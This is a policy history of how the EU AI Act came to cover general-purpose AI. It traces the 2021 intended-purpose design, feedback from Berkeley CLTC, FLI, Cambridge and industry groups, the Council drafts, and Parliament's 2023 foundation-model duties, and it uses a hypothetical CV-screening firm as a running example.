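# UC Berkeley CLTC's 2021 feedback on the proposed EU AI Act, and what became of its call to cover general-purpose AI

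## April 2021: a proposal built around the intended purpose of each AI system

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The law now puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The Commission's first draft contained no rules written specifically for such AI. In 2021 the AI Security Initiative, a research group at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) of the University of California, Berkeley, reportedly sent the Commission feedback urging it to bring general-purpose AI under the law. Jessica Newman reportedly co-wrote the feedback.

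The draft sorted AI systems by the purpose that each system's maker declared. A general-purpose system has no single purpose to declare, which is why CLTC had to ask for the Act to cover such systems.

### How the proposal was to become law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend the text, and both must adopt it. Part of the bargaining happens outside the formal stages, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the proposal. In these closed negotiations, called trilogues, the three institutions agree on one text. The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement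 it.

After publishing a proposal, the European Commission invites written comments from anyone. The feedback period for the AI Act closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 contributions. By then, Parliament and the Council already had the draft, so a contributor who wanted a different text needed members of Parliament or national governments to take up the point. The *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the draft mentions an earlier chance to comment, a broad consultation that followed the February 2020 White Paper in which the Commission first set out its approach.

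### Four levels of risk

The European Commission presented the draft on a page titled *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), where it described the aim as addressing "risks of specific uses of AI" and divided those risks into four levels.

At the highest risk level, the draft banned two kinds of manipulative system, certain social scoring by public authorities, and police use of "real-time" biometric identification (such as live facial recognition) in public places, though police could still use it for purposes such as finding missing children. At the lowest level, the draft imposed no duties and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Most software fell into this group, and a European Parliament summary gives spam filters and video games as examples. Some systems in between carried light transparency duties. Makers of chatbots had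 to design them so that people would know they were dealing with a machine, and professional users of emotion recognition or deepfakes had to disclose that they were using them.

Nearly all the weight of the law rested on the remaining level, high-risk systems. Some systems fell into it because they were products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covered, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Others fell into it because their use appeared in Annex III, a list attached to the draft. The annex had eight areas:

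- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democracy

The Commission could later add uses within an area, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council. It could not add a new area.

A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for its training data, and write technical documentation. It would also have to design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the company would assess its own compliance and apply the CE mark. Under the new regime, only remote biometric identification would need an outside examiner, and only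 until official technical standards existed. The maximum fine for using a banned practice or breaking the data rules would be €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

The draft resembles toy safety law because, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, much of its wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. That decision makes the manufacturer responsible for checking a product because the manufacturer has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". This assumption is sensible for a trampoline but often false when one company builds software on another company's model.

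### How a declared purpose settled the risk class

The draft defined "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider means a system, as the provider describes that use in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The "provider" was the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The two definitions worked together in a fixed order:

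1. Find the provider, the company whose name is on the system.
2. Read what that provider says the system is for.
3. Compare that purpose with Annex III and the list of product-safety laws.
4. If it matches, the system is high-risk and the provider carries the main duties. If it does not match, those duties never arise.

None of these steps depended on how capable a system was, how much computing power went into it or how many other products relied on it. The intended purpose also determined how strict the duties were. Training data had to be sufficiently accurate, complete and representative "in view of the intended purpose of the system". A model without an intended purpose therefore escaped classification, and a developer who wanted to comply voluntarily would have had trouble determining what data was good enough.

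OpenAI had already released such a model, GPT-3, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. GPT-3 is a language model that continues whatever text a person gives it. Developers used it through an API, a connection that lets one company's software call on another's. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, use GPT-3 as their main example of a system with no intended purpose. They attribute the mismatch to path dependence, arguing that the White Paper had tied high risk to the sector and the intended use, and that the Commission kept this approach although the technology had changed.

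They also argue that the scandals of the preceding years had shaped lawmakers' idea of AI. In one, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that scored American defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was essentially a statistical regression on a handful of variables, built for one job. To a lawmaker who pictures AI this way, asking what a system is for and what data went into it would seem to cover most of what can go wrong. The timing is consistent with this account, since the White Paper preceded GPT-3 by four months, but doesn't prove it, because the Commission had ten months to notice GPT-3 before proposing the Act and had reasons of principle for regulating uses anyway.

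General-purpose systems also fit poorly with the draft's rules outside the high-risk category. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine someone using GPT-3 to write posts for Twitter and ask who the provider of that chatbot is. The draft assumed that a vendor assembles a bot and sells it, but with GPT-3 the person typing the prompt does much of the assembling. If the duty to disclose fell on OpenAI, every output might have to end in "#bot", which makes little sense for a model that can equally well produce fake legislation. They found a similar weakness in the ban on manipulative systems. Because the ban depended on intent, a vendor could sell a general-purpose system, leave the harmful configuration to the customer, and deny having intended any harm.

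### A CV-sorting tool, under the April 2021 text

Suppose a firm of ten people sells software that ranks job applications. The firm could not afford to train a language model, so it pays for access to a large company's general model. It instructs the model to compare each CV with the job description, adds an interface, and sells the result to employers under its own brand.

This tool would clearly have been classed as high-risk. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) quotes Annex III as covering systems "intended to be used for recruitment or selection of natural persons", and the entry specifically included screening or filtering applications. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* names CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses. The proposal would have treated the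 three companies involved as follows.

| Company | Position under the April 2021 draft | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The small firm | Provider of a high-risk system | All the high-risk duties, from risk management to the CE mark |
| The employer that buys the tool | User of a high-risk system | Follow the firm's instructions and monitor the tool in use |
| The language-model company | Supplier of a general model with no declared high-risk purpose | None of the high-risk duties |

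The firm with ten employees therefore had to vouch for a system whose most important part it had not made and could not inspect. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius list what the technical documentation had to include: the origin of the training data, how they were labelled and cleaned, the computing resources used, the role of any pre-trained model, and the system's performance on particular groups of people. The firm could describe its own instructions and any data it had added. It could not know which texts the language model was trained on, or how the model company had filtered them, unless that company chose to tell it.

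Testing would have helped up to a point. The firm could submit pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and see whether the rankings changed. If they did, it could rewrite its instructions and try again, but it could not look for the cause in the training data or retrain the model. It also could not be sure the result would last, since the model company might update the model after the test.

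The draft made some allowance for this. Providers that reconfigured a pre-trained model, instead of training their own, could meet suitable equivalents of the training-data rules. Suppliers of pre-trained models should also cooperate with providers "as appropriate", according to a recital in the law's explanatory preamble. Recitals create no duties of their own, however, and a ten-person firm has little bargaining power over a company that sells to thousands of customers.

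The draft's rules on bias testing made matters worse. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which a developer may need to find out whether a system discriminates. The draft created an exemption for this kind of testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The small firm could therefore have used the exemption, while the language-model company, which was far better placed to correct a bias at its source, could not have relied on it for a model outside the high-risk class.

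### The case for regulating uses, and the gap

The Commission had good arguments for its design. In its memorandum, it promised to limit the rules to "the minimum necessary requirements" and to aim them at concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern. The same language model can sort CVs and translate a menu, and it would be odd to require the documentation expected of a medical device for both uses. The harm to a rejected applicant also depends on what the job requires, who is applying and whether anyone reads the CVs that the tool ranks last. The small firm and the employer can find these things out, but the model company mostly cannot.

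A law that regulates AI by its use also covers simple systems. COMPAS, which used few variables, would have escaped any rule that applied only to the most advanced models, yet judges and probation officers received its scores. Such a law also goes out of date more slowly. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the definition of AI as "technology-neutral". With such a definition, the Commission did not have to guess in 2021 what the models of 2025 would look like.

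These are strong reasons to regulate the CV-sorting tool according to its use, but weaker reasons to regulate nothing else. If the underlying model marks down applicants with foreign names, the fault can reach every recruitment product built on it. Under the April 2021 text, each small firm would have had to discover the fault separately, without access to its source. Because the rules depended on declared purpose, the model company also had a reason to say as little as possible about high-risk uses, or to rule them out in its terms. That incentive outlasted the draft. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies.

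National governments could not easily have filled the gap. The draft placed duties mainly on high-risk systems but harmonised the marketing of all AI systems, and EU law generally stops member states from adding their own requirements in a fully harmonised field. A country that wanted language model makers to disclose their training data before selling there would have needed the Commission's approval under narrow exceptions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the result a "cliff edge" between systems with many rules and systems with practically none, and find it hard to justify.

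The Commission could not cover general-purpose models by updating Annex III either, because it could only add uses within the annex's eight areas, and such a model is not a use. Covering these models required Parliament and the Council to amend the proposal.

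## Summer 2021: the Berkeley submission and the other feedback on general-purpose AI

The AI Security Initiative at Berkeley reportedly asked for such a change in 2021. It is a small part of CLTC, which dates from 2015 and belongs to the university's School of Information. The initiative started work in 2019, according to the University of California, Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative*, a 2026 job notice, and writes guidance for companies and policymakers on managing AI risks. Much of CLTC's other work has little to do with AI. For example, its students help nonprofits defend against hackers.

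Jessica Newman led the initiative at the time. In its review of 2020, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity calls her a research fellow and describes the initiative's main publication of that year, an analysis of 35 attempts to put AI principles into practice. The center also thanks Facebook, Microsoft and several foundations for their support. At some point Newman also worked as an AI policy specialist for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and sent the Commission its own feedback. The OECD's undated profile, *Jessica Cussins*, lists the Berkeley and FLI posts side by side. *Jessica Newman*, a profile from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the FLI post among her earlier ones. Neither profile shows whether she held both posts in the summer of 2021.

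We did not consult the text of the Berkeley submission, and our searches found no independent account of its contents. We therefore could not verify reports that Newman co-wrote it and that it asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. We also do not know how the group defined such AI, what duties it proposed, or which companies it wanted to bear them.

### What the Berkeley researchers told a US agency

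Comments that Newman and five colleagues sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 15 September 2021 give some idea of how the group was thinking that year. NIST was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Newman, Anthony Barrett and Ifejesu Ogunleye signed for the AI Security Initiative, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Caroline Jeanmaire for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Brandie Nonnecke for the CITRIS Policy Lab, also at Berkeley.

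They wrote that risk assessment focused on intended uses has "important limitations". They thought developers should consider intended uses, but that focusing on these would miss other foreseeable uses and misuses, and more of them as systems became more general. Their example was GPT-3, which could match, and in some cases beat, systems tuned for a single task. They suggested borrowing from cybersecurity the "misuse case", a description of how an attacker, or a user making a mistake, could do harm with a system.

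They also proposed that developers assess how general a system is. Ideally, a quick, cheap check would clear most systems, and the few that proved highly general would get a deeper risk assessment that looked further ahead and continued for longer. They worried about general models partly because a weakness in one model could cause failures in several critical fields at once.

The comments to NIST are not evidence of what the group told the Commission. They were sent almost six weeks after the EU feedback period closed, and half the signatories came from other centres. NIST's framework was also voluntary, so the signatories did not have to settle which company in a supply chain should be legally responsible, the hardest question in the European debate.

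The comments mention the EU proposal and credit it with considering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended purpose. But under the draft, a provider had to consider foreseeable misuse only if its system counted as high-risk, and a general model with no declared purpose would not have counted.

Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke remained interested in general-purpose AI and later co-wrote a risk-management profile for it, as CITRIS reports in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Another co-author, Nada Madkour, is now director of the AI Security Initiative.

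### Researchers and nonprofits: the draft assumes narrow AI

On 10 August 2021, six researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which covered general-purpose AI. The Cambridge researchers worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI). The six supported the draft's risk-based approach but doubted that it would keep up with the technology. They pointed to GPT-3 and to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned several games, as signs of a market where one company builds a general system and others adapt it.

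The Berkeley submission described a company that fine-tunes a general language model (trains it further on more specialised data) and sells it for legal or healthcare decisions. It said the draft did not make clear whether the original provider or the downstream provider had to meet the high-risk requirements, and warned that this uncertainty could create loopholes. It "strongly" recommended that the Commission deal with the problem before general systems became more dominant in the market.

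The draft partly answered this by defining the provider as whoever put a system on the market under its own name, which suggests the downstream company. But the definition also mentioned whoever "develops" a system, and both companies in this example had done some of the developing, so the doubt was reasonable. Clarke and colleagues made a cautious request, asking the Commission to consider how to regulate "high-risk uses of general purpose systems". Under that approach the law would still regulate uses, so a model that nobody had yet put to a high-risk use could have stayed outside the rules.

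Another of their proposals would have changed more by deleting the condition that limited the Commission to the eight areas of Annex III when it added high-risk systems. Their example was a digital assistant that gives people financial, legal or medical advice, which did not seem to fall under any of the eight. They also wanted the Commission to be able to list systems that do substantial harm to society even where the harm to each person is negligible, such as an assistant that nudges millions of users towards one ideology. And they suggested that the EU's public database of high-risk systems might one day record a model's parameter count (a measure of its size) and the computing resources behind it.

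The Future of Life Institute (FLI) challenged the method of classification itself. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) appeared on 4 August, two days before the feedback period closed. The reading notes *Brakel2021FLIPosition* quote its central argument here, that future systems will be "even more generalised than GPT-3", so the law should require a complete risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. The paper contrasts this with sorting systems by "a limited set of stated intended purposes".

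Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, illustrated the problem with school software. The draft would regulate an AI system that assesses students' performance, but would have "nothing to say" when the same system makes biased recommendations in teaching materials. According to the reading notes *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, the paper also cited GPT-3, which had produced sentences that often linked Muslims to bombs and murder. This kind of bias is present before any customer has chosen a purpose for the model, so it is a better argument for examining the underlying model than the school example, which a longer list of regulated uses might have covered.

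FLI's proposal would have mattered a good deal for the CV-sorting tool if it had applied to the model company. Recruitment is a foreseeable use of a language model, so the company could not have avoided assessing it by leaving it out of its sales material. But it is hard to know where such an assessment ends. *Brakel2021FLIPosition* objects that the foreseeable misuses may be infinite, citing DALL-E, an image generator that can imitate a well-known artist's style. The other objection, in the second set of notes, is that the paper says little about how the assessment would work in practice. Both objections are fair. A list of high-risk uses is crude, but a company can at least tell when it has finished checking its product against the list.

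FLI and the Cambridge group also differed on how to keep the law current. Clarke and colleagues wanted the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board, which was meant to coordinate national authorities, to be able to propose changes to the annexes. FLI's 2021 position paper on the AI Act called for the board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions". That would have solved the problem of the eight fixed areas by letting an unelected board rewrite a law, which the writer of the notes calls risky. General-purpose AI later became a higher priority for FLI, whose *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) open with it.

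The complaint also circulated among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about advanced AI. *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care*, a post on their online forum, lists improvements that people in and around the movement commonly suggested. One responds to the complaint that every definition in the draft "assumes that AI is specialized and narrow", meaning built for one kind of task. The post says "only minor changes" would let the Commission regulate general systems with many intended uses. It also says that acting quickly mattered because major EU laws, such as the data protection regulation (GDPR), tend to get few big updates even decades after they pass, so a gap in the AI Act could last.

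The drafting changes might well have been minor, but which company would carry the duties was a significant question, and the post says little about it.

These groups overlapped, so their agreement is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks. The Future of Life Institute developed its position in close consultation with researchers and think tanks including CHAI, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, and two of CHAI's staff signed the NIST comments with Newman. A handful of the 304 responses also can't show how widely other contributors shared the concern.

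### Industry: the company that chooses the use should comply

Business groups noticed the same gap but wanted lawmakers to fill it differently. The US Chamber of Commerce submitted its *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) on 6 August, the last day of the feedback period. It asked for a narrower definition of AI, because the draft's list of techniques included statistical and optimisation methods that industries had used for years. It also asked for a clear rule that whoever turns a "general-purpose tool" into a high-risk AI system should have to meet the high-risk requirements.

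If a language model is only a tool, and becomes an AI system in the customer's hands, then the company that trained it has nothing to comply with, and the ten-person recruitment firm would have to meet all the requirements. Yet the Chamber also cites a study for the Commission that put the cost of setting up a quality management system, one of the high-risk duties, at up to €400,000, and says that few startups or small businesses could pay it. Under the Chamber's rule for general-purpose tools, those businesses would have to pay that cost whenever they built a high-risk product on somebody else's model.

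In its response of 29 July, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2021) said it was unclear how, or even whether, the draft applied to general-purpose AI. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and 80 member companies. It recommended that "deployers", the organisations using a system, bear the primary responsibility, because only they know whether anyone has fed more data into the system and only they can verify what it ends up doing. The original provider, it argued, cannot know in advance whether a customer's use will be high-risk.

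This argument is strong when applied to uses, because the recruitment firm knows that its product ranks job applicants and the model company may not. It is much weaker when applied to the model itself, because the model company knows more about the training data than the recruitment firm does. CIPL partly conceded this when it wrote that providers of general-purpose AI "could, of course, provide all information necessary" for deployers to comply. The word "could" leaves open what happens if they decline. "Deployer" is also ambiguous, since in the recruitment example it could mean the firm that built the tool or the employer that bought it.

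DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for the digital industry, published its first findings on 10 August. It also thought the definition of AI was too broad, and it supported the focus on high-risk uses. Its main complaint was that a provider "cannot reasonably foresee all potential uses of the system", or the data that customers will use to retrain it. DIGITALEUROPE did not single out general-purpose AI, but this complaint applies especially to it. It thought the draft's provisions for shifting responsibility from provider to user were insufficient for complex supply chains, and it wanted companies to be free to divide the duties by contract.

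Contracts would suit two companies of similar size, but a large model company's standard terms could pass every duty down to a small customer.

Ten organisations, including CIPL and the technology trade groups CCIA and ITI, raised the subject again on 4 October in a *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). They argued that the draft put the main burden on providers, which was "particularly challenging" for companies offering general-purpose APIs or open-source models (models that anyone may download and reuse). Their example, which CIPL had already used in July, was an open deepfake-detection tool that a police force later adopts. The tool's makers may never learn of that use, and the organisations said that such providers often lack the knowledge and the means to meet the Act's obligations.

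The letter's reading of the draft is hard to reconcile with the intended-purpose rule, which spared the makers of such models, but the companies evidently did not trust the rule to protect them. They feared that the draft already covered them, so they had reason to want lawmakers to write an explicit exemption for general-purpose AI into the Act. The Cambridge researchers also had reason to want the Act to name general-purpose AI, because they feared that the draft might leave a loophole for its makers.

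## November 2021 to June 2023: from an exemption to duties for model developers

The explicit exemption that some companies wanted was the first of the requested changes to appear in a draft. National governments take turns holding the Council presidency for six months, and the government in the chair drafts the compromise texts that the others discuss. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021, and on 29 November it circulated a partial rewrite of the proposal with a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems".

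### Slovenia's exemption, November 2021

The Slovenian presidency defined general-purpose AI systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. According to the accompanying recital, which Open Future quotes in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), such a system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Because the systems would have had no intended purpose, their makers would have had none of the high-risk duties.

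The duties fell on whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. A company became the provider if it sold the system under its own name for a regulated purpose, used it for such a purpose, or built it into a product that had such a purpose. This applied whether or not the company had modified the system, and whether or not the system was open source.

The presidency had explained its thinking a week earlier in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It wrote that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether someone else's product complies. The new rule was close to what the US Chamber of Commerce had requested in August. But the presidency credited only written comments from 18 governments and discussions inside the Council, so the resemblance doesn't show that lobbying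 produced the rule.

Article 52a would have answered the Cambridge researchers' question about which company had to meet the high-risk requirements: it was the downstream one, here the ten-person recruitment firm. Compliance would have been no easier, because the firm would have had to document training data it had never seen, and the language-model company would have had no binding duty to help. The word "uses" seems to have brought in some employers too. An employer that skipped the firm's product and pasted CVs straight into the general model would apparently have become a provider itself, with the same paperwork as a software company.

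ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, argued that exempting model developers would shift the work of compliance to the companies that build on their models, as the Future of Life Institute recounts in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Small firms might find this work too expensive or technically impossible, in which case they would lose access to the most advanced systems and Europe would fall behind the United States and China. Even with the developer's help, a small firm would bear full responsibility for any damage the model caused, without a proper way to seek redress from the developer.

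The claim about technical impossibility is the strongest, because the recruitment firm cannot describe data that another company keeps secret, however much it spends. The claim about Europe's competitiveness is a forecast, and small firms might equally have filed thin documentation and hoped that nobody checked.

FLI added that a single language system could underlie several hundred applications, so one flaw could spread to all of them. It wanted developers to meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in full and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It also wanted them to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and register their systems in the EU database. The original developer and the company adapting the system could both count as providers.

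FLI also wanted an outside examiner to check every general-purpose system before it was sold. That was stricter than the Commission's rule for recruitment software, which let makers assess their own products. Because FLI's definition covered any system that could perform functions such as translation, a general translation model might have needed an outside audit even though a CV-sorting tool built on it did not.

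### France's reversal, May 2022

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022. On 13 May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), it deleted Article 52a and proposed Articles 4a to 4c instead. The stated aim was to divide responsibility fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them.

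The French definition kept Slovenia's list of functions but covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform them, including open-source systems and pre-trained models. If such a system might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its provider had to meet the requirements on:

- risk management
- training data
- technical documentation
- instructions and information for users
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

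The provider also had to assess its own compliance, apply the CE mark and monitor the system after release. France left out the costly quality management system, as well as logging and human oversight, which depend heavily on the finished product.

Providers of general-purpose AI were to read any reference to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules as its "possible use" in a high-risk system. A developer could therefore no longer avoid the duties merely by declaring no purpose, as it could under the 2021 draft. The clause also dealt with an objection to FLI's 2021 proposal, that a search for every foreseeable misuse has no end, because France limited the search to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list was still long. A language model could plausibly sort CVs, mark exams and help assess asylum claims, and its developer would have had to consider each of these uses.

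Under this text, the language-model company would have had to manage the risk that its model ranks job applicants unfairly, and give the recruitment firm the "necessary information" to comply. The firm would have remained the provider of the CV tool, but it would have gained a legal right to information that the model company could previously have refused to share. However, the cooperation had to respect trade secrets "as appropriate", and a model company could argue that the make-up of its training data was a trade secret.

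There were also two exemptions from these duties. One covered small and medium-sized developers, so a laboratory with a hundred employees and modest revenue could have supplied a model to thousands of recruitment firms and left each of them in the same position as under Slovenia's proposal.

The other exception was open to developers of any size. Article 4c exempted a provider from all the duties in Article 4b, including the duty to share information, if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions that came with the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Read strictly, that condition would have ruled out almost every provider of a language model, since any of them has reason to expect that some customer will try to use the model to screen CVs. A looser reading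 would have let providers qualify by adding a paragraph to their terms of use. If the exclusion was valid, the recruitment firm could either give up its product or build it in breach of the terms, without the developer's help.

Opponents of the new duties organised over the following months. In September, ten industry associations urged policymakers to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, as the software trade group BSA reported in *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). In October 2022, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the free copyright licences of that name, argued in *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that duties on the makers of general-purpose AI were unnecessary, because the Act already covered whoever built a high-risk system on top. It added that makers who wanted to sell to the high-risk market had an incentive to cooperate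 anyway. If lawmakers insisted on rules, it said, the rules should not constrain open-source tools and should concentrate on cooperation between makers and the users they have an ongoing relationship with.

Creative Commons and ALLAI both feared that a few large companies would end up controlling AI, but they drew opposite conclusions about duties for model developers. Both can be right, because Creative Commons was thinking of volunteer projects that publish models and would bear compliance costs, while ALLAI was thinking of small firms that buy access to models and lack information about them. The argument from incentives works poorly for the recruitment firm, since a developer with thousands of customers loses little if one leaves. It works better for open models, which a downstream firm can at least examine and retrain.

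### The Council's general approach, December 2022

Czechia held the presidency from July 2022 and produced several more drafts. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the last one to ministers without changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position, called a general approach, on 6 December.

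The general approach kept France's definition almost word for word but changed the duties. France had listed particular requirements that would apply directly. The general approach extended all the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, but only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act. This is a follow-up rule on which a committee of national representatives votes, but Parliament does not. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to work out how each requirement should apply. The governments had agreed that model developers should have duties but postponed deciding what those duties were. The presidency pointed out that member states would "keep the final say".

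The Czech text kept Article 4c but tightened two of its requirements. The French text had required providers to exclude "any" high-risk uses, which could have been read as excluding just one of them, and the Czech text changed "any" to "all". The French text had also required providers to act only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The Czech text required them to act whenever they detected or heard of misuse, in proportion to its scale and seriousness.

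For the CV-sorting tool, the result lay between the Slovenian and French drafts. The recruitment firm would have carried the full high-risk duties. The language-model company would have had to cooperate with the firm, unless it had validly excluded such uses, but its duties on data and risk would not have applied until the implementing act. The firm might have avoided the high-risk duties through a new exception, which covered listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to lead to a significant risk. But a tool that determines which CVs a recruiter reads would be hard to describe as purely accessory, even if the recruiter makes the final choice.

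Business groups still objected. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, complained that broad rules for general-purpose AI conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach, and Allied for Startups, in *AI Act & startups* (2022), called the definition of these systems very broad. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also objected in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that lawmakers were leaving the central question to the EU's administration. This last complaint was fair whichever side one takes, since neither the recruitment firm nor its supplier could have worked out from the text what the supplier would be required to do.

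Bitkom's amendments would have weakened the duties considerably. A supplier's exclusion of high-risk uses would have held unless it was promoting its system for them. A supplier could also have let a particular customer use the system for a high-risk purpose if the customer agreed in writing to take on the supplier's obligations, and the supplier would then have had to give that customer the essential information. A large bank might find this reasonable, but a firm of ten people would probably have had to sign to get access at all.

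### Parliament's foundation models, June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its language models, on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the ambassadors agreed on their text. Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

In April 2023 researchers led by the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and others published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. They argued that the data and design of such models create risks that companies further down the chain cannot effectively reduce. This is slightly overstated, because the recruitment firm could correct some faults after testing its tool with paired CVs. But the researchers were right that only rules for the development stage would address faults in the training data.

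They also opposed letting developers shed responsibility through "a standard legal disclaimer", which critics feared Article 4c would allow. But they liked the Council's definition because it covered more than chatbots. Sarah Myers West of AI Now gave Amazon's facial recognition service Rekognition as an example in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023). Mehtab Khan of Yale said regulators examining a model that imitates musicians might look at where the company got its data, how much of it was under copyright, and what licence terms the company was following.

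Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It distinguished general-purpose AI systems from foundation models, which the Council had treated as the same thing. A general-purpose AI system could be used in, and adapted to, many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". A foundation model was the underlying model, trained "on broad data at scale", designed for generality, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

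Most of the new duties fell on the developers of foundation models. They would have to:

- assess and reduce possible risks through design, testing and analysis
- govern their training data, including by checking it for bias
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- comply with environmental standards
- prepare the technical documentation that downstream companies need for their own compliance

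Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, would also have to make clear that the content came from AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

These duties applied whether or not anyone put the model to a high-risk use, so a developer could not avoid them with a disclaimer. Parliament stated that it was not classifying foundation models as high-risk. Creative Commons got less than it wanted, because Parliament exempted many open-source components but expressly denied the exemption to foundation models. Parliament also fell short of what AI Now wanted by excluding simpler multi-purpose models from the foundation-model category. An image-recognition service might therefore have escaped the new duties even though it fitted the Council's definition.

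The recruitment firm would have been better off under Parliament's text than under any earlier one. Its supplier would have had to check the training data for bias and document the model, even if the supplier's terms of use forbade recruitment. A supplier offering access through an API was to keep cooperating with the firm for as long as the service ran, unless it handed over the model with extensive information about its data or restricted the service so that the firm could comply without further help. This cooperation would have helped when the supplier updated the model, because an update could invalidate the firm's earlier tests. Parliament also wanted to free small companies from unfair "take-it-or-leave-it" terms imposed by a stronger supplier.

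The firm would still have been the provider of a high-risk tool, and rightly so, because a developer's general check for bias reveals little about how the tool ranks applicants for a particular nursing job. The employer would also have had more duties, including assessing the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it and telling applicants that it was in use.

### What ChatGPT changed

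Lawmakers were working on how the Act should treat general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT, contrary to the common story that ChatGPT prompted its inclusion. Slovenia circulated Article 52a a year and a day before the release, and France proposed duties for developers more than six months before it. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute reported that several parliamentary committees had already suggested amendments on general-purpose systems, and that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had proposed a definition much like the institute's. West told Hendrix that discussions about the expert brief of April 2023 also began before ChatGPT.

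ChatGPT more plausibly changed how Parliament treated general-purpose AI. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, called the new duties perhaps the most significant departure from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The case for ChatGPT's influence is strongest for the rules on generative AI. The Council's articles on general-purpose AI had no equivalent of the requirement to publish a summary of copyrighted training data, and the European Parliament's summary of the June 2023 vote names ChatGPT as an example of the systems these rules would cover.

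The case that ChatGPT led to the separate category of foundation models is weaker, because FLI was already using that term in its May 2022 paper, which pointed out that most applied language models were built on only a few general systems. Without ChatGPT, Parliament would probably still have put some duties on developers, but it is harder to say whether those duties would have applied to the model itself, regardless of its developer's terms of use. Parliament took the duties it adopted into the trilogues, where it faced a Council position that the ambassadors had settled before ChatGPT was released.

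## June 2023 to December 2026: the final rules and their enforcement

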